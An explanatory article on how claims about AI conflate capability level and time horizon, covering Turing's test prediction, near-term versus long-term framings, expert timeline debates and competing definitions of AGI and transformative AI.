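# Capability level and time in debates about AI: present, human-level and superintelligent systems

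## What a claim about "AI" leaves unsaid

People use the term "artificial intelligence" (AI) for existing computer programs and for hypothetical machines that would match or far exceed human ability. The sentence "AI cannot replace programmers" could be about any of these. It is true of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules and cannot write a program, but false of an imagined machine that does everything a human programmer does, equally well and for less money, if employers are free to use it. The coding tools of 2026 lie somewhere in between. A speaker who says only "AI" leaves unclear which of these systems they mean and how far ahead they are looking.

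In *AI cannot replace software engineers* (2024), Winston Tang, founder of the coding-practice website LeetCode, argued that the work takes creativity, collaboration and problem-solving, qualities that AI "will never match". "Never" covers all future systems, but Tang could observe only the systems of 2024. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told the World Economic Forum that models might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all of what software engineers do end-to-end" (Fortune, 2026). If Tang had limited his claim to the products of 2024, Amodei could have agreed with him.

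A month later, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) reported a bolder claim by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, that the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of the year. Amodei had spoken of tasks rather than a job title, and firms may keep hiring under the old title after a model has taken over most of the tasks. Cherny did at least give a date. In October 2026 the job-tracking firm Extern counted roughly 174,000 live postings for "software engineer", up from about 139,000 in July, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?*

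"Programmer" is also ambiguous. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics separates computer programmers, who write code to someone else's specifications, from software developers, who design systems and take charge of projects. It expects programmer employment to fall 7 per cent between 2025 and 2035 and developer employment to grow.

### Turing's prediction of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing made a claim about future machines that others could check. He replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits to play so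 well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

Turing's forecast gives a date, a memory size, a test, the length of the test and a success rate. He also said how to check it, which was to wait until the end of the century and run the experiment. He made a looser forecast too, with no figure attached, that by then educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

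Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, judged that the Loebner contest of 2000, a public competition based on Turing's game, had disconfirmed Turing's 70 per cent prediction. Most commentators agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, though the philosopher Jack Copeland objected that Turing's "about fifty years" does not mean exactly fifty.

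A quarter of a century later, an AI system reached the success rate Turing had predicted. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) report 1,023 games, each with a five-minute limit, in which an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side. When OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy, slangy young person, interrogators took it for the human in 73 per cent of games. They were right in the other 27 per cent, far below Turing's ceiling of 70 per cent. Without the persona, undergraduates identified GPT-4.5 correctly in about 72 per cent of games, just above the ceiling, and paid online participants in about 58 per cent, well below it. The researchers also included ELIZA to check that interrogators could catch a weak opponent, which they did in 77 per cent of its games.

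Turing's date was still wrong by some twenty-five years, however loosely one reads "about". His memory size was also too small, at least for the machines that have succeeded so far. LLaMa-3.1-405B, the other model that succeeded with a persona, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so even at one binary digit each it would need about four hundred times the storage he allowed. Because Turing stated the parts of his prediction separately, we can tell which of them were wrong.

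Even so, the bare claim "AI has passed the Turing test" is ambiguous, because people score the game differently. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70 per cent come from Turing's forecast. His criterion for passing was that the interrogator should go wrong as often with the machine as in a version of the game where a man pretends to be a woman. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that several accounts nonetheless use the forecast as the scoring rule, while others require the machine to do better than chance at passing for the human. Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if interrogators could not reliably tell it from a person, which is a stricter bar than fooling them 30 per cent of the time.

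### Capability level, period and scope

Turing specified two things that Tang left open. One is the *capability level*, meaning which tasks the AI system under discussion can do, how reliably, and compared with whom. The other is the *period*, the span of calendar time that a claim covers. Together they make up the *scope* of the claim.

Turing was careful about the first of these elsewhere in the paper. He imagined a reader asking why the experiment shouldn't be tried straight away with the computers of 1950. He replied that he was asking whether there are imaginable computers that would do well in the game, not whether all digital computers would or whether those then available would. A poor result from the Manchester machine would therefore not have settled his question.

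A writer can give the sentence about programmers a scope in the same way: "Before the end of 2028, no AI system will turn a customer's written request into a working, tested release, without human help, as often as an engineer with five years' experience does." This prediction may be wrong, but two people who disagree about it know what they are disagreeing about, and in 2029 they can check who was right.

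Most arguments about AI concern one of three broad capability levels.

*Near-term AI* is AI that exists, or that engineers can build with known methods and without a major breakthrough. It includes the coding tools of 2026 and the improved versions their makers could produce by continuing their current approach. People can examine these systems, or very similar ones, directly.

*Human-level AI* matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which people and which tasks count, and matching the average adult is a much lower bar than matching the best specialist in each field. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is usually a synonym, though it also has several competing definitions.

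*Superintelligence*, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds people, or large organisations of people, across nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is too narrow to qualify.

A capability level does not imply a date. Two people may mean the same kind of system by "human-level AI", yet one may expect it in three years and the other in a hundred.

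### When a system exists and when people feel its effects

A date in a claim about AI can refer to when someone builds a system or to when that system changes how people live and work. Software engineering shows that the two can be far apart. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With AI agents, the developers produced eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that reach users. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that AI has sped up building the software, but people still do most of the work of deciding what to build and delivering something the team can take responsibility for.

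From this they conclude that better capability alone will not bring mass layoffs, however good the systems become. The GitHub figures support this claim about effects only for the tools those developers had. For far more capable systems, the claim rests on two arguments. The first is that the decisions worth a human's time become higher-level as machines take over the simpler ones. The second is that societies can choose, through law and professional norms, to keep people accountable. A reader who doubts the second argument could accept every figure and still expect mass layoffs later.

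Even the effects of one technology do not all appear at the same time. Sky News Arabia (2026) reported on a November 2026 paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Microsoft Research about the spread of AI coding tools among multinational firms. A year after firms adopted the tools, their quarterly rate of hiring for technical jobs was 29 per cent lower, but their total number of employees had not fallen similarly. Effects can also appear before the AI that supposedly causes them is in use. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21 per cent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2 per cent had made them because of AI they had put to use.

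### Two meanings of "time horizon"

A time horizon is usually how far ahead a plan or forecast looks, and "period" has that meaning here. An investor with a ten-year horizon, for example, cares about the next ten years. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task that a system can complete, which is called the *task horizon* here.

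A task horizon is the length of task that a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. If a system completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, its task horizon is four hours at 50 per cent, even if the system finishes them in ten minutes. If its success rate drops as tasks grow longer, its horizon at 80 per cent will be shorter, perhaps one hour. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, describes a related scheme by the researcher Richard Ngo, who ranks systems by the human time that tasks require. A "1-second AGI" can do most things that take a person a second, such as recognising an object in a picture, and a "1-month AGI" can do things like developing a new app.

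The two senses of "horizon" are easy to confuse because both are measured in hours, months and years. "AI with a one-month horizon" might refer to a forecast about the coming month, or to a machine, perhaps a decade away, that can do a month's work unaided. A forecast can also use both senses, such as a prediction that AI will reach a task horizon of one month within three years.

### Where the words came from

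Older texts divided AI into strong and weak, or strong and narrow. The philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" as a name for the thesis that a computer program can have a mind in exactly the sense that people do. Other writers then used the phrase for human-level AI, in contrast to "narrow AI", which does one limited kind of task. The two meanings are separate, because a machine could program better than anyone alive without settling whether a program can have a mind. A reader who meets "strong AI" in an older text therefore has to find out whether the author is discussing ability or minds.

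The idea of superintelligence is older than Searle's phrase. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. Like Turing, Good gave a date, but he described no experiment for deciding whether a machine was ultraintelligent. No machine came close by 2000, so his forecast could be judged without one, but a borderline case would require such a test.

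The term "artificial general intelligence" became popular through a 2007 book of that title edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, and researchers have held an annual conference under the same name since 2008. "General" contrasts with "narrow" and refers to the breadth of what a system can do. Using the term does not commit anyone to Searle's thesis about minds.

### Uneven ability in late 2026

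None of these terms was designed for the systems of late 2026, which excel at some expert work but remain unreliable at other work, a profile known as *jagged capability*. In coding, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI has already taken over most of the labour of writing code. They also cite SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions with coding agents, in which only 44 per cent of the agents' code survived into the developers' saved work. Code that users accepted without supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The developers volunteered, so the figures may not be typical. AISafety.info expects that AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at every task. People who judge a system by its best work will therefore announce human-level AI, and perhaps superintelligence, years before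 people who judge it by its worst work, even if both groups are assessing the same system.

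## "Near-term" and "long-term": dates, capabilities and effects

People who study AI's effects on society often divide issues into "near-term" and "long-term". Typical near-term issues are data privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. The typical long-term issue is a superintelligence that nobody can control. Writers use the two terms for dates, but also for how capable the AI is, how long its effects last, how well anyone understands those effects and how bad they could be. An issue can therefore be near-term in one respect and long-term in another.

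### Four dimensions in one pair of words

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared the definitions that other researchers had given and found four dimensions in them:

- *Capabilities*: whether the issue concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts*: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- *Certainty*: whether people understand the issue fairly well or can only speculate about it.
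- *Extremity*: whether effects of every size count, or mainly the very large ones.

All four are matters of degree. Some of the definitions also use a different dimension for each term. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by time, as those that society is "grappling with today". He defined long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. Job losses fit both definitions, because people already argue about them and more capable AI could cause more of them. An issue can also fit neither definition, such as a harm that today's software will cause in 2040 but that nobody has noticed yet.

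In 2019, Edward Parson and colleagues made a different switch, from existing or imminent applications that bear on current legal, political or social concerns at the near end to "the existential risks of extreme AI advances" at the far end. The criterion changes from impact to extremity, which leaves out modest harms from very advanced AI, such as superhuman translation software putting interpreters out of work.

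Prunkl and Whittlestone think certainty and extremity are better understood as motives for choosing a research subject than as meanings of "near" and "long". A researcher who wants to prevent the largest possible harms must accept some speculation, while one who wants firm evidence will mostly study existing systems. They suggest that this tension may be a central cause of the split between the two groups. Moral views also affect the choice, since someone who gives priority to the worst-off may work on fairness whatever they think about certainty.

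### Capabilities and impacts as two axes

Prunkl and Whittlestone then draw a plot with capabilities along the bottom, from current to very advanced, and impacts up the side, from immediate to long-term.

A racially biased algorithm that helps officials decide who gets parole belongs in the lower left, because it is a current system that harms people now. The upper left is for lasting effects of equally modest AI, which falls short of AGI. If biased systems keep one generation poor, the next may inherit the disadvantage, and applications that need a lot of personal data may permanently change what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone place their own research in this quadrant because they think others have neglected it. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* adds that language models running fake online personas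 could do lasting damage to public debate.

Human extinction caused by a superintelligence goes in the upper right, because the AI is advanced and the effect is permanent. The lower right would include a case in which call centres dismiss most of their staff within a month of a company releasing a human-level system.

That last example shows that the vertical axis is ambiguous. If "immediate" means soon after today, the lower right stays empty unless advanced AI arrives soon. If it means soon after the system's release, the call-centre example belongs there even if the release is in 2090. Duration is a further complication, since an extinction next year would be both immediate and permanent. Prunkl and Whittlestone list duration among the things that the two terms conflate, but they don't give it an axis.

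### Baum's mixed definition

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute lists six dimensions: chronology, feasibility, certainty, capability, impacts and urgency. By "impacts" he means how strongly the AI of a given period affects society at that time, which is closer to what Prunkl and Whittlestone call "extremity" than to what they call "impacts".

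Baum had earlier named the two camps *presentists*, who favour attention to existing and near-term AI, and *futurists*, who favour attention to AI that could radically transform the world. In his account, presentists tend to stress feasibility, certainty and urgency, while futurists stress capability and impacts. Few people on either side define their terms by dates.

He himself defines near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that needs no major breakthrough, but long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is whatever lies between them.

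Baum tests the distinction between "near-term" and "long-term" AI on two hard cases. The first is the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s and which the US Air Force plans to fly through the 2050s. Military equipment can keep old technology for a long time. A 2016 report found that some US nuclear weapon systems still used 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. If engineers fitted the bomber with current AI algorithms and nobody replaced them, it would still be running "near-term" AI some thirty years from now. The second case is AGI that arrives early. If the more optimistic researchers are right about when AGI will arrive, "long-term" AI could appear within 25 years. The old bomber might then be in service at the same time as aircraft flown by AGI.

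The definition handles both cases consistently because it classifies systems rather than dates. Its weakness is that one system can be both near-term and long-term. If developers had a clear path to AGI with known methods, AGI would be near-term by feasibility and long-term by capability, and there would be no medium term.

### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

Confusion between dates and capabilities undermined a public argument in 2016. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, replied with a survey. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows one question on his behalf, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80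 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent never.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. On their account, his argument runs like this:

1. Most experts expect superintelligence in more than 25 years or never.
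2. Anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
3. Experts who put superintelligence beyond that horizon do not consider it a threat to humanity.
4. Therefore few experts consider it a threat.

The survey supports only the claim about dates. Etzioni did not ask his respondents whether superintelligence was a threat, and Russell was a counterexample to the third step because he answered "more than 25 years" but thought the threat was serious.

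Bostrom's argument, in outline, has different premises:

1. People may one day build superintelligent AI.
2. Such a system could do enormous and irreversible harm if its objectives were wrong.
3. Preventing this takes work that has to begin well in advance.
4. Therefore the work should begin before anyone knows the date.

None of Bostrom's premises includes an early date for superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell quote him as saying it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is near. Only the quarter of respondents to Etzioni's survey who answered "never" disagreed with any of Bostrom's premises. The rest expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, and Dafoe and Russell joke that Etzioni could have used that as his headline.

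They also cited a survey by Bostrom of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or worse for humanity. Bostrom's survey is better evidence about perceived danger than Etzioni's, because Bostrom asked about danger. But he asked about human-level AI, and "on balance bad" covers much milder outcomes than extinction.

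Dates still matter somewhat to Bostrom's argument, because when to start depends on how long the work takes. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), which argued for an early start, gave a rough estimate. It did not consider human-level AI likely within two decades, but it said that making smarter-than-human AI safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. If the preparation takes 40 years, work that starts today will finish ten years too late for a system that arrives in 30 years, but it can wait if the system is 500 years away. Etzioni's top category included both dates, so his survey could not show which situation his respondents had in mind.

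In his published reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and said that his key point had been to assess risk with data. He did not address the objection about dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the risks at that time.

Etzioni later proposed a list of capabilities that would warn of AGI, which is more relevant to Bostrom's argument. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, the list included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. The full Turing test would come too late to serve as a warning. People could use such a list to decide when to start preparing, if enough time remained between the warning signs and AGI. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's five-minute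 Turing tests makes it less safe to assume there would be enough time, though Etzioni may have had a harder version of the test in mind.

### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made a more famous case for leaving such risks alone. In an interview quoted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. That might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. At the same event, Ng predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years", according to Higginbotham (2016) in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

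Ng's comparison combines a claim about dates with a claim about what early work can achieve. If true, the claim about dates would help him, because several centuries leave plenty of time for decades of preparation. But he offered it as a guess, saying that it might be hundreds or thousands of years and that he didn't know.

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied by comparing superintelligent AI to an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. This is a good reply to the argument that superintelligent AI is fifty years away, but a weaker one if it is five hundred years away. It also does not address Ng's claim that early work is unproductive because we know almost nothing about the AI,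 since astronomers would know a good deal about the asteroid.

Russell also thought that Ng's Mars analogy was wrong. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He compared this to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. Under such a plan, it would be useful to work on an air supply before anyone had landed.

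Whether AI has an equivalent of the air supply depends on whether research on current systems carries over to later ones. Baum cites a 2016 study of AI safety by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which was framed in terms of near-term AI but which Amodei described as relevant to long-term AI too. Amodei was assessing his own work, so his opinion shows only that Ng's claim was open to dispute. But unlike Etzioni's survey, Ng's claim contradicts one of Bostrom's premises, and someone could hold it while expecting AGI within ten years.

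### A medium term for both camps

Baum hoped that presentists and futurists might find common ground. His *medium-term AI hypothesis* is that there is an intermediate period whose AI and social issues matter from both perspectives. Presentists might care because familiar problems continue into it. Autonomous weapons, for example, could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians when he wrote, but medium-term weapons might. Futurists might care because developers would be designing AGI during that period. The hypothesis could fail, he writes, if the medium term is a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists.

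The hypothesis is more likely to hold if there is more continuity between current AI and AGI. Baum's strongest example is governance, because institutions last. The United Nations Security Council still has the permanent members it had after the Second World War, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has operated since 1988. An AI body that governments set up to address privacy or employment might still exist when AGI arrives.

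Baum's other cases are weaker. He is unsure whether competing AI projects can agree to restrain themselves, since governments guard their sovereignty, software is hard to contain and voluntary initiatives are new. He expects armed forces to stay involved in AI but doesn't know whether they will matter to the development of AGI. He also asks whether research towards AGI will earn companies profits along the way, which would make it harder to restrain. He calls the support for his hypothesis "mixed", which seems right. He assessed what the two camps ought to care about given their values, and left it to others to ask them what they do care about.

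Some writers define the medium term in years. The University of Cambridge piece recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, as a compromise between the two difficulties of the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is new and hard to change once it is established. A breakthrough can eliminate Baum's medium term but not one defined in years, though a range of years doesn't indicate what kind of AI to expect. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested 5 to 10 years ahead, a period that began in 2025 and now includes tools that write most of a program's code.

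### What became of the labels

Some issues that researchers called "long-term" are now current. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described wide-scale job loss as a long-term concern, although Ng had already expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years. By 2026 some executives had cut staff in anticipation of AI. These cuts do not yet amount to wide-scale job loss, but companies and governments now have to address the issue.

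AGI may be moving from "long-term" to "near-term". *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026) reports that an article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the best existing systems already count as AGI. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on catastrophic risks, sets a higher bar but thinks the matter is debatable. If the *Nature* article is right, and the systems it calls AGI meet Baum's standard of human-level general intelligence, those systems are both near-term and long-term by Baum's definitions.

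The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also shifted. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline to advanced AI meant roughly 10 to 20 years, whereas many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Someone who predicted 15 years both then and now could therefore have moved from the "short" camp to the "long" one.

Researchers now talk more often about "AI ethics" and "AI safety", but these terms describe much the same two groups. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses "AI-Ethics" for the community concerned mainly with immediate impacts and "AI-Safety" for the one concerned with existential threats. The groups also still disagree about priorities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists, among the obstacles to cooperation, the charge that future risks distract from present harms.

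Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how far apart the two fields are. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had an AI model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 59 papers did what they call critical bridging, which means facing the disagreements while looking for shared problems. The 95.4 per cent figure is weaker evidence of a divide than it seems, because a paper gets the lowest score for engagement if it never mentions the other field, and an author writing about bias in loan decisions may have no reason to mention extinction.

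One advantage of the new names is that someone can work on the safety of an existing system without seeming to contradict themselves. But the names still encourage people to assume that severe harm requires advanced AI and that ordinary harm comes from present AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks for the field of AI safety. Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice to say which capabilities and effects you mean still applies.

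### Planning when nobody knows the date

Ord's essay discusses how to plan for *transformative AI*, which he defines by its effects on the world rather than its resemblance to people. He suggests three rough markers: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because changes on that scale would disrupt most plans that had not yet produced their benefits.

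Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much about the date for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. He recommends "broad timelines", meaning a probability distribution spread over many years. His own has a median of 2038, and its middle 80 per cent runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Even forecasters known for early dates spread their probabilities over many years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives 2028 as the most likely year for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 per cent chance that it will come after about 2050. If it has not arrived by 2029, people who remember only the 2028 date may wrongly think his forecast has failed.

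Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to pick whichever credible date they like best. This would be like a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and planning only for the case where it doesn't. The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until transformative AI is almost here and only crude responses are left.

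Instead he recommends hedging. Governments and others should give an early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. They should also plan for a late arrival, in ways that don't depend on today's circumstances. By 2035, governments, leading companies, chip suppliers and public attitudes to AI may have changed.

Ord calculates the expected value of a slow project as (1 − *p*)*V*, where *V* is its value if it pays off in time and *p* is the probability that transformative AI arrives first. The calculation assumes that the project is worth nothing if it doesn't pay off in time. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The book's expected value is therefore 80 per cent of *V*, and it beats a quick project if *V* is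 more than 1.25 times the quick project's value.

The answer depends heavily on the distribution. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a five-year project begun in 2026 is more likely than not to finish too late, so it would have to be worth more than twice as much as a quick one. Ord adds that work done now may be worth more because few people are doing it, which also favours quick projects.

The same reasoning improves on the argument between Etzioni and his critics. Both sides needed to know how likely AI was to arrive before the preparations were complete. A survey of expected dates can help answer that only if someone also estimates how long the preparations take. If the preparations take thirty years from 2026, Ord's distribution gives a better than even chance that transformative AI comes first.

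Ord thinks different people can prepare for different dates, with some working on an early arrival while others found research fields, train students or write books. He thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for an early date. He suspects that specialists in AI risk make the opposite mistake and neglect work that needs five years or more, though he admits that it is hard to know everything they are working on.

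## Human-level AI and AGI: what the threshold means

A forecast of human-level AI means little unless the forecaster defines "human level". Suppose a company claims that its software prepares tax returns as well as a person does. Many adults struggle with anything beyond a simple return, so the software could match the median adult and still be much worse than an accountant. It might get 99% of simple returns right but only 60% of complicated ones. It might also need an accountant to check its work, or cost more than an accountant.

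Before anyone can test the claim, the company has to make four choices:

- *Which tasks?* A single task is not enough. Google's search engine has beaten every individual at recalling facts for at least a decade, as Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out, and nobody calls it AGI.
- *Which people?* For skilled work the choice matters enormously, since the median adult cannot fly an airliner at all.
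- *How reliably?* Small error rates add up over a long job. A system that gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time finishes the whole job correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent.
- *With what help, and at what cost?* A person may supply instructions, tools or corrections, and the machine may be cheap or ruinous to run.

Even the human side of the cost comparison is open to argument. The foundation ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on puzzle games, paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game they attempted. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation also priced the energy the testers' brains used as if it were electricity, and got less than a tenth of a cent per game. A machine that costs a dollar per game costs less than a tenth as much as a human by the first figure, but about 1,500 times as much by the second.

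### Definitions by tasks and people

The researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss helped to popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s. By Voss's account in Fortune (2025), they meant a system that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". The word "any" makes this definition strict, because a single ordinary task that the system could not learn would disqualify it, but "competent" makes it vague. Other researchers later raised the standard to matching any human expert at all tasks. Nobody is an expert at everything, so a system that met this standard would have a wider range of abilities than any person.

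By the definition in OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than humans at "most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" limits how much help the system may have, but the charter does not specify which humans it must outperform or how reliably. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "economically valuable" involves a value judgement. For example, a carer is paid to look after an elderly person, while a daughter who does the same work for her parent is not. The definition also covers work in general, including physical jobs such as nursing and bricklaying, which puts a system confined to a computer at a disadvantage.

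OpenAI has also described AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A brilliant AI adviser that could not carry out a project by itself might meet this definition but would not meet the one in OpenAI's charter.

Fletcher and Khan quote definitions of AGI from two other companies. Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft describes it as the point at which AI can match human performance at *all* tasks. Surveys of researchers use other terms, such as "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour".

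Many of these definitions combine the range of a system's abilities with how good it is at each one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates the two. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with language models because they were general. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig said AGI had already arrived because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, generality is the only requirement, so a system could be mediocre at everything and still count as AGI.

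In their 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade a system by both its range and its performance, which they express as percentile bands of skilled adults. A system can therefore be far above most people at one task and still a beginner across a wide range of tasks. Fletcher and Khan like the framework because it treats AGI as a path with stages, but they think it leaves the hardest problem unsolved, which is deciding which tasks count and how to sample them fairly.

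In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed combining scores in ten domains of human cognition into a single total. A total is easy to compare from year to year, but it can hide a serious gap. If the ten domains count equally, a system with full marks in nine and none in long-term memory scores 90 per cent, even though as an employee it would not remember its colleagues from one day to the next.

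### Definitions by learning and by effect

François Chollet, who created the tests that ARC Prize runs, thinks that all such lists of tasks measure the wrong thing. In his 2019 account, which Fletcher and Khan summarise, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill, not how much skill it has. With enough training data, a developer can make a system perform well without making it learn efficiently. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from fifty games and the other from fifty million, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, with the same efficiency.

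Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had gone further in 2007 and left people out altogether. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

where μ ranges over all computable environments, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. The agent gets credit for doing well anywhere, and more credit for doing well in simple environments. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The formula also has no point marked "human level". To find one, researchers would have to estimate the scores of actual people, and then they would again have to choose which people.

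Ord's three markers are one way to define transformative AI. AISafety.info gives an older definition from Holden Karnofsky, under which AI is transformative if its impact is at least as big as that of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. His colleague Ajeya Cotra gave the example of a "virtual professional" that can do most remote jobs. Karnofsky has also argued that AI able to automate research and development would be enough for an explosive impact, even if it did not qualify as AGI.

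Defining AI by its effects removes the need to choose which tasks and people to compare it with, but creates a new ambiguity. AISafety.info's summary refers both to AI that is "powerful enough" to transform society and to AI that actually transforms it. If a machine could do all remote work but governments kept it locked up, it would be transformative only in the first sense.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested a test that could be applied before AI causes a new Industrial Revolution. Fletcher and Khan report that in his "Economic Turing Test" an AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they account for. This threshold defines "most" and lets the employer decide how reliable the agent must be. But an employer might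 hire a mediocre agent because it is cheap, and that agent would not meet the charter's definition, which requires outperforming humans.

| Definition | Tasks | People | Reliability | Help and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss, Legg and Goertzel | Any cognitive task | A competent human | "Reliably", with no figure | Not stated |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Not stated | Highly autonomous; cost not stated |
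| AISafety.info on human-level AI | Most cognitive problems | An average human | Not stated | Not stated |
| ARC Prize | Any skill a human can acquire | "A human" | Not stated | As little experience as a human needs |
| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Half of all jobs, weighted by money | Whoever else the employer could hire | Good enough to be hired | No human stand-in; the employer judges the price |

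### Jagged capability and the missing moment

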